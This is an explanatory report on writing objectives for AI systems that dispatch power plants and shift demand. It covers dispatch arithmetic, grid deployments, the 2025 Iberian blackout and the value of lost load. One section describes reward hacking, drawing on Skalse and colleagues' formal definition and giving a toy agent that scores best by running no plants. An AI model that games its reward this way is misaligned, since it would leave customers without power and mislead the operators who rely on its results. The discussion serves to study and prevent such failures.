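# Specifying objectives for AI systems that dispatch power and shift demand

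## How grids are dispatched and where AI optimizers act

Every few minutes, a program at a grid operator calculates how much each power plant should produce, and the plants adjust their output to match. The calculation has an objective, usually to meet demand at the lowest total cost, and many limits that the solution must satisfy. It now also covers batteries and the consumption of some homes, factories and data centers, and a growing share of the software learns its behaviour from data instead of following an engineer's formula. Specifying the objective means deciding what counts as cost, which limits may be exceeded, and who goes without power when there is too little. An optimizer gives no weight to anything the specification leaves out, so a mistake in the specification can lead to bad results even when the calculation is correct.

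### What the operator has to keep true

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so supply has to match demand at every moment. When supply falls short, generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal 50 or 60 cycles a second. If it drops far enough, protective equipment automatically disconnects consumers or power plants, and the disturbance can spread.

Lines can also carry only a limited amount of power. An overloaded line heats up, sags and may switch off automatically, which pushes its power onto neighbouring lines. Operators therefore prepare for the sudden loss of any one large element, whether a plant, a line or a transformer. Under this rule, called the N-1 criterion, a grid with N elements in service must keep working with one fewer. Meeting it costs money even when nothing has failed, because operators leave some line capacity unused and hold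 some plant capacity in reserve.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) balances about 1,250 generating units, with a total capacity of 142.6 GW, for more than 27 million customers, according to its 2025 white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*.

Grid operators decide roughly a day ahead which plants will run, because many plants take hours to start and starting them costs money. This step is called unit commitment. They then set the output of the running plants, typically every five minutes, in a step called economic dispatch.

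### Dispatch as a minimization

In its simplest form, economic dispatch is this problem:

minimize Σ cᵢ·pᵢ

subject to Σ pᵢ = D; 0 ≤ pᵢ ≤ Pᵢ for every plant; and the flow on every line ≤ its limit.

Here pᵢ is the output of plant i, cᵢ its price per megawatt-hour, Pᵢ its capacity and D the demand. The first line is the objective, and the lines below it are constraints. In a market, cᵢ is the price the plant's owner offers, which may differ from the cost of generating the electricity.

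In a simple example, a grid has 100 MW of demand and two plants. Plant A offers 80 MW at $20/MWh but is at the far end of a transmission line. Plant B offers 60 MW at $60/MWh and is next to the consumers. If the line can carry all of A's output, the cheapest dispatch uses 80 MW from A and 20 MW from B, at a cost of 80 × 20 + 20 × 60 = $2,800 an hour. If the line can carry only 70 MW, B must supply 30 MW and the cost rises to 70 × 20 + 30 × 60 = $3,200 an hour.

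| | No line limit | 70 MW line limit |
|---|---|---|
| Output of plant A | 80 MW | 70 MW |
| Output of plant B | 20 MW | 30 MW |
| Total cost per hour | $2,800 | $3,200 |
| Price at plant A | $60/MWh | $20/MWh |
| Price at the consumers | $60/MWh | $60/MWh |
| Shadow price of the line | $0 | $40/MWh |

The shadow price in the last row is the saving from relaxing a limit by one unit. One more megawatt of line capacity lets a $20 megawatt-hour replace a $60 one, saving $40 an hour. This holds only up to 80 MW, beyond which A has no more power to send and extra line capacity saves nothing.

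The two price rows show locational prices, the cost of supplying one more megawatt at a particular place. When the line is full, an extra megawatt of demand costs $20 at A's end, because A has spare output that it cannot export, and $60 at the consumers' end, because only B can supply it. The difference between the two prices is the line's shadow price. Without the line limit, the price is $60 at A's end too, because A has already sold all its output and B must supply any extra megawatt. Real networks are more complicated because power divides over parallel paths, but the same principle applies.

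Suppose that everyone pays or receives the local price and that plants' offers equal their true costs. Consumers then pay $6,000 an hour with or without the line limit, but the limit eliminates plant A's hourly margin of $3,200. Of that, $400 covers the extra cost of generating at plant B, and the other $2,800 is the difference between what consumers pay and what the plants receive. Economists call this difference congestion rent, and market rules have to assign it to somebody. The dispatch objective includes only the $400 because it measures production costs, not how payments are divided.

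Unit commitment adds the choice of whether each plant is on or off. Suppose B cannot run steadily below 40 MW. B can't be switched off, because the line brings in only 70 MW, so A has to drop to 60 MW. The cost becomes 60 × 20 + 40 × 60 = $3,600. The on-off choices must also account for start-up costs and minimum running times. With hundreds of plants, the number of on-off combinations makes unit commitment much harder to compute than dispatch.

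The example grid also fails the N-1 test, which these cost figures don't reflect. If plant A or its line fails, B can supply at most 60 MW, leaving 40 MW of demand unserved. Changing how the two plants share the load doesn't help, because B's spare capacity is always 40 MW less than A's output. Adding the reserve requirement as a hard constraint would therefore leave the optimizer with no feasible solution. To pass the test, the grid needs another plant or consumers who will immediately cut 40 MW of demand.

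Demand response is the second of those remedies, and it is also useful on ordinary days. Suppose some consumers near B will use 10 MW less in return for $50/MWh. With the line at its 70 MW limit, that offer displaces the last 10 MW from B, and the hourly cost falls from $3,200 to $3,100. No household can offer 10 MW, but an aggregator could combine 5,000 homes that each switch off 2 kW. The operator deals with one offer at one price, and the aggregator's software picks the homes according to the aggregator's own objective.

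### Three kinds of optimizer

The traditional kind is a solver, a program that takes an objective and constraints in mathematical form and computes the best answer. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) describes its solver for the country's main electricity market in *Dispatch information*. The solver's objective is to maximize the value of trade subject to the constraints, which for a fixed demand amounts to minimizing cost. When no answer can satisfy every constraint, penalty factors guide which ones the solver violates. People can read and debate such an objective, but they cannot assume that the input data is correct. ERCOT traced most of the price anomalies in its real-time market to erroneous input data for the dispatch program, and warned that its rule-based checks could leave some problems undetected for more than six months.

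A reinforcement-learning agent learns to act without being given the best actions or a full model of the grid. It tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a number called the reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward over time. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation.

Reward misspecification is a gap between the reward as written and the outcome its designers wanted. In a crude example using the two-plant grid, a designer flips the sign of the solver's objective and uses it as the reward, so an hour costing $3,200 scores −3,200. The solver also had a constraint that output must equal 100 MW. If the designer forgets to include it and nothing else enforces it, the best-scoring policy runs neither plant, which scores zero and leaves all customers without power.

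Nobody would deploy that agent, but the same structure turns up in rewards that look sensible. In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of what goes wrong. Write J₁(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π under the reward as written, and J₂(π) for the same quantity under the reward the designers truly care about. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

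J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A change that looks like an improvement on paper can make things worse. The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A reward for the attic and bedroom is not hackable, even though it omits the kitchen, because it never ranks one clean room above two. So an omission is harmful when the things left out can together outweigh something the reward includes.

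That comfort is limited, because Skalse and colleagues proved that once an agent may choose any policy, including randomized ones, the only safe pairs of rewards are those that rank all policies identically or in which one reward is constant. For any other pair, some change of policy raises one reward while lowering the other. The proof does not show that training will find such a change, and the paper leaves open when an imperfect reward is safe enough in practice. Still, because a grid's designer cannot list everything that matters, the result is a good reason not to treat a reward as harmless just because it looks close to the intended one.

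The newest kind of optimizer is a language-model agent, a system that takes instructions in ordinary language, plans several steps and calls other programs. It may write the optimization problem itself, or call a solver or trained policy built by someone else. The risk is that it gets a correct solution to the wrong problem. If an agent omits the line limit when it sets up the two-plant example, the solver will return the exact answer to that problem, $2,800, with a schedule that overloads the line by 10 MW.

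Language-model agents do much better when other tools do the arithmetic. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) built EVAgent, which matched the optimum found by a standard optimization package and cut unmet energy by a factor of 7.5 to 9.5 compared with a language model working alone. Another of their agents, which tries to fix violations in simulated failures, repaired 17 of 39 cases and reduced total violations by 52.3%. This is useful to an engineer but would be poor performance for an unsupervised controller. They recommend that the agent organize and explain, trusted tools compute, and a verification step determine what gets reported.

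Some systems combine different kinds of optimizer. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Active Distribution Network Voltage Control via LLM-RL Collaboration*, had a language model schedule slow voltage equipment such as tap-changing transformers while a reinforcement learner adjusted solar inverters. A person judging such a system has two specifications to read, the language model's prompt and the reinforcement learner's reward.

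### Where AI acts in late 2026

Grid software is advisory if a person makes a decision before its output reaches the equipment, and otherwise it is in control. By this definition, most AI on power grids in late 2026 forecasts and advises. *Market Insight*, from the industry research firm Verdantix, found that adoption was accelerating in forecasting, asset intelligence and system planning but was limited in real-time autonomous control.

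Forecasting is the most established use of AI in US grid operations. As of August 2025, ERCOT was running machine-learning tools that predict how full the grid's batteries will be and how much power large flexible consumers will draw, at five-minute steps for the next two hours and hourly for up to a week. A tool to catch price anomalies was in development. ERCOT listed faster real-time optimization only as a potential use. It also thought language models might one day recommend emergency actions such as load shedding, but warned that their probabilistic nature limits their reliability in critical applications.

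Forecasts affect dispatch indirectly by supplying D, the demand in the dispatch problem, and errors in them are expensive. Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* (2026) reported that Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned utility, was adopting Google's weather model for this reason. According to its chief financial officer, a one-degree error can mean a difference of about 100 MW in demand, and a shortfall on a very cold or hot day can cost up to $100,000 an hour in emergency power. For a shortfall of the full 100 MW, $100,000 an hour is $1,000/MWh, compared with $60 for the expensive plant in the example. The utility also plans to let AI agents carry out multi-step processes autonomously, but declined to say which ones.

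The most advanced advisory system with public numbers belongs to the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which oversees reliability for much of the western United States. Owners of plants and lines send CAISO more than 700 new requests a day to take equipment out of service. Khuhro, an executive at OATI, which built the system with CAISO, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that language-model agents now review more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. The agents also flag anomalies and answer questions about procedures, with citations. Human reviewers keep the final authority. Khuhro gives speeds but no error rates. Khuhro also describes work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory on agents that check for overloads, call conventional power-flow solvers and re-run the failure analysis on any action they recommend.

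Two other American announcements concern future uses of AI, and neither is evidence that an AI system is setting plant output today. MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, said it would use Microsoft's AI technologies to operate its markets and plan its system, according to RTO Insider's *artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026). *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the federal Energy Department is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time.

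The evidence for Europe is weak. POWER Magazine's *AI-Powered Grid Management* (2026), a press release ahead of the trade fair EM-Power Europe, credits AI with stabilizing grids and cutting curtailment (the forced reduction of wind and solar output). Because it is promotional material rather than an operator's account of what its software is allowed to do, it doesn't establish how much control European control rooms have given to AI.

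China has the most ambitious stated plans. *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025), a policy from the country's planning agency (NDRC) and its National Energy Administration, calls for exploring AI models in decision support and dispatch control. Its goal is to have at least five specialized large models in deep use across the energy industries by 2027. State Grid, the largest grid company, has deployed its trillion-parameter Guangming model at its headquarters and 27 provincial-level subsidiaries, according to ChinaNews' *State Grid's 'AI + Guangming Foundation Model'* (2025).

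A grid company can use an AI model without letting it control the grid. At State Grid's Jiaxing subsidiary, a "virtual chief dispatcher" named Qihang detects anomalies, drafts work orders and makes phone calls. China Daily (2025) described a human dispatcher using it to handle a fault hours after a typhoon made landfall, and reported the company's claim that it cuts the time dispatchers spend finding information by 30%. In Dialogue Earth's *How far can AI improve China's power grid?*, Gao Hongchao, a scientist on China's national virtual power plant project, said that on a grid that prioritizes reliability, "you can't make full use of AI for dispatch." One obstacle Gao named is that current law cannot assign responsibility for the tools' errors.

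In at least one clear exception, State Grid's pilot in Xinchang County, Zhejiang province, uses a reinforcement-learning agent that issues commands itself. Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, as solar output surged, the agent ordered hydropower units to stop and changed the operating mode of five local lines, which eliminated a reverse flow of power. The article also reports that the pilot area's renewable consumption rate rose about 32% over a year, but it does not separate the agent's contribution from other changes or describe the agent's reward.

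The missing reward matters because the agent stopped one renewable source, hydropower, to make room for another, solar. If the hydropower units have a reservoir, little is lost because the water can generate electricity later. Without one, the water runs past unused, and a reward that counted only solar absorption would still score the hour as a success.

Direct control is further along on the demand side, where a single mistake usually does less damage. The system being controlled is often a virtual power plant, a group of small batteries, generators and flexible loads that an aggregator runs as one plant. State Grid's Shanghai system adjusts users' devices within seconds, according to ChinaNews. Dialogue Earth reported that AI tools in Shenzhen reduced peak load on more than 150 occasions between 2023 and 2025, although Gao thought the integration of AI into virtual power plants was still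 at a very early stage.

Data centers are the newest flexible load. Emerald AI's software responds to a utility's request by slowing, pausing or relocating computing jobs. In a British test, it cut an AI workload's power use by more than a third in under a minute, Utility Dive reported. The company says that utilities keep full dispatch authority and that data centers set floors to protect critical work. Silicon Valley Power, a Californian utility preparing a pilot, wants more control. Its chief operating officer called full control of the breaker "non-negotiable" for data centers that want a faster connection and extra capacity.

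Any account of where utilities use AI is incomplete, because some do not disclose what they run and many, according to an expert interviewed for *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026), could not reconstruct what an AI system did. In September 2026 New York's utility regulator found the actual extent and scope of AI use "unclear" and ordered the companies it oversees to file a complete inventory, according to Utility Dive. The order covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", which is broad enough to include a conventional dispatch solver as well as a learning agent. It also asks utilities for their AI policies, procedures and protocols.

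## Listing what the grid needs and finding what no price covers

The inventory that New York's regulator ordered will list the AI systems that utilities run. Anyone writing an objective for such a system first needs a list of everything the grid must get from its plants, batteries and consumers to keep working. Along with energy, most power plants supply several other services on that list, often without separate payment.

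### Six services and how a grid secures them

A first list for almost any grid has six entries:

- Energy: the megawatt-hours that consumers use.
- Reserves: spare capacity that can quickly replace a failed plant or line. What they are worth depends on the cost of a blackout.
- Voltage support: keeping the voltage in each part of the grid within its limits.
- Inertia: the resistance of heavy spinning generators to a change of speed, which slows the fall in frequency after a plant fails.
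- Ramping: raising or lowering output fast enough to follow events such as sunset on a grid with a lot of solar power.
- Local capacity: plants inside an area that the lines cannot fully supply from outside, such as plant B in the two-plant example.

For each entry, the designer should find out whether anyone pays for the service, whether a rule requires it, and whether anyone measures delivery and acts on a shortfall. If all three answers are no, the grid is relying on the assumption that owners will provide the service anyway. A rule without enforcement is only a little better, because an owner who ignores it loses nothing. In either case, the service is an unpriced reliability service, meaning that the grid needs it to stay stable but nobody is paid to provide it or penalized for withholding it.

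### Why a minimizer uses up what it does not count

Let x be a schedule for all the plants, c(x) its cost, and s(x) the amount it provides of some service missing from the specification. Define

C(r) = the lowest c(x) among schedules that meet the listed constraints and have s(x) ≥ r.

Raising r can only rule out schedules, so C(r) never falls as r rises. Let s₀ be the largest amount of the service available at the lowest cost. A solver that ignores the service will deliver at most s₀, because any more would cost extra and the objective doesn't reward it. The omission does no harm if the grid needs less than s₀, but the solver will always leave the grid short if it needs more.

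In the two-plant grid, suppose demand is 75 MW, the line can carry 80 MW, and only a running plant at B's location can keep the consumers' voltage within limits. The cheapest schedule takes all the power from A, at 75 × 20 = $1,500 an hour. Keeping B on at its 40 MW minimum would cost 35 × 20 + 40 × 60 = $3,100 an hour. The solver therefore switches B off, which saves $1,600 an hour but loses the voltage support. A constraint that B must run would prevent this, and so would crediting B's voltage support in the objective at more than $1,600 an hour.

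For most of the history of power grids, s₀ was large. Coal, gas, nuclear and hydro plants have heavy spinning generators that supply inertia and can control voltage, so a grid that bought enough energy got much of the rest as a by-product. When solar and wind displace those plants, s₀ shrinks, but only the lower cost shows up in the objective. Australia's energy market rule-maker, the AEMC, has warned that investment in "essential system services" must come before coal plants retire.

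AI safety researchers call this kind of damage a negative side effect, meaning that an agent harms something its objective leaves out. Analysing grid control with categories from AI safety goes back to *Learning to control in power systems* (Dobbe, Hidalgo-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020). The paper illustrates four safety problems from the AI literature with one case study on regulating frequency and another on controlling a distribution network, and describes measures that reduce the risks. It advises making safety risks central to the design of a learning controller. Researchers were slow to follow this advice, and *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) found that work on machine learning for grids had mostly pursued practicality and paid little attention to safety. It also showed that many learned controllers perform badly when an attacker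 adds noise to their measurements.

Those papers cover test systems and design. The best evidence of what happens on a real grid when important services go unpriced comes from a blackout that investigators did not blame on AI.

### How voltage can rise out of control

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. About 50 million people were affected, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators investigated, and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls it the first blackout of its kind in Europe, because the cause was voltage that was too high. (ENTSO-E is the association of European grid operators.)

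In an alternating-current grid, coils and capacitors store energy and give it back twice in every cycle. Engineers call this back-and-forth flow reactive power and measure it in Mvar. It averages to zero, so it does no useful work, but it changes the voltage. By convention, coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage nearby, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage.

A transmission line acts as both coil and capacitor. As Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains, its production depends on the voltage V and its absorption on the current I:

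net reactive power produced = a·V² − b·I²

Here a and b are constants for the line. V stays nearly the same, so the result depends mainly on the current. If the current halves, absorption falls to a quarter. Lightly loaded lines therefore push the voltage up. Operators sometimes switch lines off at night so that the remaining lines carry more current and absorb more.

Sending a lot of reactive power over a long distance also requires a large voltage difference between the two ends, which the limits don't allow, so whatever absorbs it has to be close to the problem. Conventional generators can adjust their absorption smoothly and automatically. Operators can also connect shunt reactors, which are large coils. The inverters that link solar and wind plants to the grid can absorb reactive power too, although a plant already at full output would have to sell less energy to make room.

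### The morning of 28 April

Spain had struggled to control voltage six days earlier. According to Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren, abnormal voltages on 22 April led protective equipment to disconnect ten railway substations, four solar plants and a refinery in Cartagena.

Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, works out each day the minimum conventional generation it needs for voltage control. On the evening of 27 April, one of the scheduled plants became unavailable. Voltage conditions appeared adequate, so the operator did not replace it. Morão (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, counts 11 thermal plants controlling voltage at 12:30 the next day, the fewest so far that year. Bialek counts 10, with few in the south-west, where most of the solar and wind plants are.

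Morão suggests a financial reason for leaving the gap. The cost of the scheme for scheduling such plants had risen from €240 million in 2019 to €1.2 billion in 2024, and critics accused the operator of excessive caution. The operator's regulatory incentive depended on how much energy it contracted for voltage control, not on reliability. Morão is interpreting the operator's motives, but the incentive has the same fault as the two-plant example, because it includes the cost of voltage support and leaves out the benefit.

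Between 12:03 and 12:22, voltage, frequency and power flows on the grid swung back and forth in two episodes. Operators calmed the swings by cutting exports to France and reconnecting lines that had been out of service. They also disconnected some reactors, because the voltage dipped during the swings. These measures raised the voltage, because they spread less power over more lines. By 12:32 the swings had stopped and the main 400 kV network was below 420 kV, within its normal range.

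Over the next minute, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, and another 208 MW of smaller wind and solar units disconnected for unknown reasons. Three big losses followed:

| Time | Place | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Granada | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Badajoz | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Sevilla and Cáceres | 928 MW |

Each loss pushed the voltage higher because the lost plant stopped absorbing reactive power (165 Mvar at Granada alone, by Morão's account) and the lines carried less current. The higher voltage then tripped more plants. Automatic load shedding, designed for a shortage of generation, made the overvoltage worse, though Bialek reports that blocking it would not have saved the system. By 12:33:24 Spain's last link to France had disconnected.

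### Who could have absorbed the surplus

Spain had plenty of equipment for absorbing reactive power. Morão puts the wind and solar capacity capable of controlling voltage at 24 GW. Spanish rules kept these plants on a fixed power factor, which holds the ratio of reactive to real power constant. At 0.98, the edge of the permitted band, a plant absorbs about 0.2 Mvar for every megawatt it generates. A plant that cuts output from 100 MW to 40 MW therefore goes from absorbing 20 Mvar to absorbing 8 Mvar, even when the voltage is already too high. In the south, 332 renewable generators on this setting were together absorbing 185 Mvar at 12:33:00. Red Eléctrica could ask for a different ratio, but it sent those instructions by email and plants had several days to comply.

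Portugal sends voltage or reactive power settings directly to renewable plants above 1 MW. No generation tripped there before 12:33:18, and the country blacked out because Spain did. The comparison with Spain supports active voltage control but cannot isolate its effect, because Portugal also has a lower voltage ceiling, 420 kV against Spain's 435 kV.

Conventional plants were required to control voltage and were paid to do it. Under Operational Procedure 7.4, their service was adequate if 75% of the samples in each hour met the standard. That permits 15 minutes of failure an hour, and the cascade took less than 90 seconds, so a plant could have absorbed no reactive power throughout the collapse and still passed. Some plants missed even this standard, and ENTSO-E's panel found that missing it had no economic consequence. Morão reports that the procedure provided for penalties, but the body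 responsible for designing them never did. The procedure had not been updated since it took effect in 2000, and a proposed revision waited four years for approval.

The margin between normal operating voltage and disconnection was also thin. Spain let its 400 kV network run at up to 435 kV, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Many plants had protection settings that broke the rules, and some tripped while the transmission voltage was still within the legal limit. Others shared a private substation with plants that had different owners, so one overvoltage could disconnect them all. When operators apply the N-1 criterion, they normally treat those losses as independent.

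Finally, staff had to connect the reactors by hand, whereas about half of those in France can connect automatically. According to ENTSO-E, about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. But in the south, where it mattered, Morão reports that 67.5% was disconnected, which came to 2,700 Mvar, some 16 times what the grid lost at Granada. Operators were already busy. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the generating companies Iberdrola and Endesa sponsored, counts more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning.

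### Did prices help to move the voltage?

Market signals contributed to the final voltage rise before the Iberian blackout, although no source quantifies their share. Power Magazine's summary of the 472-page report lists schedule changes, market signals and protective trips as reasons why renewable output fell, which also reduced reactive power absorption. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel's recommendations use the same mechanism as an example. A rapid cut in solar output after negative prices stresses the grid, and the stress is worse when the power factor is fixed.

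At a price of −€5/MWh, a 100 MW solar plant without a subsidy or fixed-price contract loses €500 for each hour it runs, so the owner switches it off. If many owners do so at once, the lines carry less power and the plants stop absorbing reactive power. ENTSO-E found that when plants had no limit on their ramping, this change was sometimes as fast as switching a piece of grid equipment.

The evidence for the role of prices is better for the morning than for the final minute. Morão, citing the Spanish government's investigation, reports that solar output rose by about 1,100 MW at 10:00 when schedules called for 2,000 MW, and that investigators attributed the gap to price signals. Between 10:30 and 11:10, voltage rose as solar plants responding to prices cut their output. For the 500 MW decline after 12:32, however, Bialek says the exact reasons for some of the events remain unknown.

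Morão goes further, arguing that the market's 15-minute trading periods added to the danger because they create 96 schedule changes a day, compared with 24 for hourly periods. One fell at 12:30, just after the operators had left the grid's voltage high. With hourly periods, they would have had until 13:00 to reassess. This is plausible, but Morão concedes that the other weaknesses would have remained.

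The market price also left out part of what cheap energy cost. Morão cites an estimate that each €1 fall in Spain's day-ahead price raises the cost of supporting services by about €0.045/MWh, because the operator has to start conventional plants outside the market. An optimizer given only the energy price would count the full euro as a saving.

### What the panel concluded and what Spain changed

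The panel found many interacting causes, none of which was an AI optimizer. Euronews (2026) reported that ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, called the event "a perfect storm of multiple factors." The panel's remit excluded liability, and Red Eléctrica (2026) maintains that it did not fail and followed the rules before, during and after the blackout. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not establish why some generators tripped, because their owners had no fault recordings.

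Even much higher inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe, according to the panel's analysis, which UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes. A popular explanation at the time was that a grid full of solar power had too little inertia, but Spain had 2.3 seconds of it, above the European minimum of 2, according to NREL, an American energy laboratory. The figure is roughly how long the energy stored in the spinning machines could replace their full output. A designer who responded to the blackout by adding an inertia constraint would have raised the cost of dispatch without closing the actual gap.

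An AI system working for a Spanish solar owner in 2025 would have had the same reason as a person to switch off the panels when prices were negative, and no reason to monitor the voltage. An AI scheduler given the operator's incentive would have had a reason to run fewer conventional plants.

Spain revised Procedure 7.4 on 12 June 2025 to let renewable plants contribute to voltage control, pv Europe reported. Red Eléctrica started authorizing plants to do so that October, and further voltage rules followed in 2026. The United States had required inverter-based plants to regulate voltage since 2016, according to Grid Strategies' *A review of reports on Spanish blackout causes and solutions*. In April 2026 Spain's competition and markets regulator opened investigations into Red Eléctrica and the large generating companies. As of August, Bialek knew of no results from those investigations.

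In its voluntary recommendations, the panel asks generators to stop using a fixed power factor wherever possible, grid operators to automate their reactors, and Spain to keep to the 380–420 kV range used elsewhere in Europe. It also urges regulators to check that their rules work and to back them with incentives and penalties.

### A completed inventory

The table below applies the inventory to Spain on the morning of the blackout. It splits voltage support by supplier because the rules differed. It also adds two services to the original six: damping, which calms oscillations, and staying connected when the voltage is high. Some large Spanish generators lacked the stabilizers that provide damping.

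The last column matters most to someone writing an objective. A service with an enforced price can enter the objective at that price. A service required only by an unenforced rule needs its own constraint, based on what plants have delivered. pv magazine reported that Spanish operators could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power they needed and what generators supplied, so a constraint there would have required building that measurement first. "Unclear" is an acceptable entry, but the designer should resolve it before an optimizer is put into operation.

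| Service | Paid for? | Required by rule? | Enforced? | What the grid relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Yes, at the market price | Yes, by schedule | Yes, through imbalance charges | Fast changes in output being harmless |
| Reserves | Yes, the operator buys them | Yes | Yes | Plants failing one at a time |
| Voltage support: conventional plants | Yes | Yes, in 75% of each hour's samples | No, nobody had designed the penalties | Plants responding within seconds |
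| Voltage support: wind and solar | No | Only a fixed power factor | Weakly; nearly 22% of the 850 highest-generating plants missed it that day | Output and voltage changing slowly |
| Voltage support: reactors | Yes, as grid equipment | Operator's own duty | Unclear | Staff having time to switch them by hand |
| Inertia | Not separately | European floor of 2 seconds | Operator tracked it | Plants running for other reasons |
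| Ramping | Through energy and reserve prices | Speed limits for some plants only | Unclear | Prices not moving many plants at once |
| Local capacity | Yes, outside the energy market | Yes, a daily minimum | Unclear whether Spain met it, according to EPRI | One missing plant not mattering |
| Damping of oscillations | Not separately | Unclear | Unclear | The existing stabilizers being enough |
| Staying connected at high voltage | No | Yes, up to 435 or 440 kV | Poorly; many settings diverged | Owners setting their equipment correctly |

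## Putting a value on lost supply and rare disasters

How much reserve a grid operator should buy depends on how much harm a shortage would do, which an optimizer can't work out from fuel prices. Whoever writes the objective therefore has to set either a charge for each megawatt-hour that consumers go without or a limit on how often shortages may happen.

### From a reliability target to a number

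Suppose a planner simulates the same year many times, with different weather and equipment failures. Simulation s has probability qₛ, leaves uₛ megawatt-hours of demand unserved and contains hₛ hours of shortage. Then

expected unserved energy (EUE) = Σ qₛ·uₛ

loss-of-load expectation (LOLE) = Σ qₛ·hₛ

EUE is the average amount of energy that consumers go without, and LOLE is the average time that the grid spends short. Some regulators count days or separate events instead of hours. The value of lost load, V, is the estimated cost to consumers of one megawatt-hour not supplied. A planner who prices reliability looks for the plan x that will

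minimize cost(x) + V·EUE(x),

while a planner with a fixed standard minimizes cost(x) subject to LOLE(x) ≤ the standard.

Suppose a failure has a probability of 0.001 in any hour and would leave 10 MWh unserved. A reserve of 10 MW would prevent the loss and costs $80 an hour. Without it, EUE is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 MWh an hour, so the reserve is worth buying only if V is above $8,000/MWh. If V is $10,000/MWh, the reserve avoids $100 an hour of expected harm. If V is $5,000/MWh, it avoids only $50, and the optimizer won't buy it.

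A fixed standard can give a different answer. If each failure causes one hour of shortage, LOLE without the reserve is 8,760 × 0.001 = 8.76 hours a year. Great Britain's standard is three hours a year, which the government kept in 2026, according to CMS's *Capacity Market reset*. A planner held to that standard would have to buy the reserve or an equivalent, regardless of V.

### What an hour without power costs

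Ofgem, the British energy regulator, describes two ways of estimating V in a review of earlier studies. One is to ask customers what they would pay to avoid an outage, what compensation they would accept for one, or what it would cost them. The other is to divide an industry's economic output by its electricity use, so an industry that adds $1 billion of value a year and uses 100,000 MWh has a V of $10,000/MWh. This is easy to calculate, but it assumes that production stops when the power does and that none of it is made up later. Surveys can account for production that continues or is made up later, but respondents have to imagine the outage, and their willingness to pay depends partly on their income, which raises a question of fairness.

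Texas ran its first comprehensive survey on the value of lost load in 2024. According to Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* (2024), each respondent considered eight outages that differed in season, timing, length and advance warning. Households said how much they would pay to avoid the outages, and businesses estimated their losses. Only 3% of the households invited in areas with retail competition completed the survey, so the results could be biased if people who worry about outages were more likely to answer.

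The table gives the results in dollars per megawatt-hour for an outage without warning on a weekday afternoon. The last column is the system-wide value multiplied by the length of the outage.

| Length | Households | Small businesses | Larger businesses | All consumers | Cost of cutting off 1 MW throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $3,964 | $666,907 | $22,721 | $35,685 | $35,685 |
| 2 hours | $3,303 | $407,229 | $12,783 | $21,326 | $42,652 |
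| 4 hours | $2,039 | $253,454 | $8,064 | $13,340 | $53,360 |
| 8 hours | $1,407 | $195,591 | $6,507 | $10,435 | $83,480 |
| 16 hours | $1,091 | $239,280 | $9,463 | $13,581 | $217,296 |

The figure for small businesses is 168 times the figure for households, mostly because V is the loss divided by the electricity the customer would have used. A shop that loses $667 in an hour when it would have used 1 kWh has a V of $667,000/MWh, even though its loss is moderate.

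The right V for an objective is the value for the consumers whom the operator would disconnect. In the reserve example, avoiding an outage is worth about $40 an hour if it would affect only households, which is half the cost of the reserve, and $227 if it would affect only larger businesses. Brattle found that leaving out customers connected directly to the transmission grid, who typically lose less of their supply when operators shed load, would raise the system-wide value to $61,394. ERCOT recommended about $35,000 for planning. It told the regulator that its planning model accepts only one V for the whole system (ERCOT, 2023).

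Averages for other systems are similar. The Southwest Power Pool, which borders ERCOT, calculated $32,503/MWh for a one-hour outage. For Great Britain, NERA's *Study on the Value of Lost Load (VoLL) in Great Britain* gives £23,271/MWh, close to the £23,575 (in 2025 prices) of a 2011 study. The two British figures are close partly by coincidence, because customers now want less compensation for a short outage but also use less electricity, and the two changes nearly cancel out.

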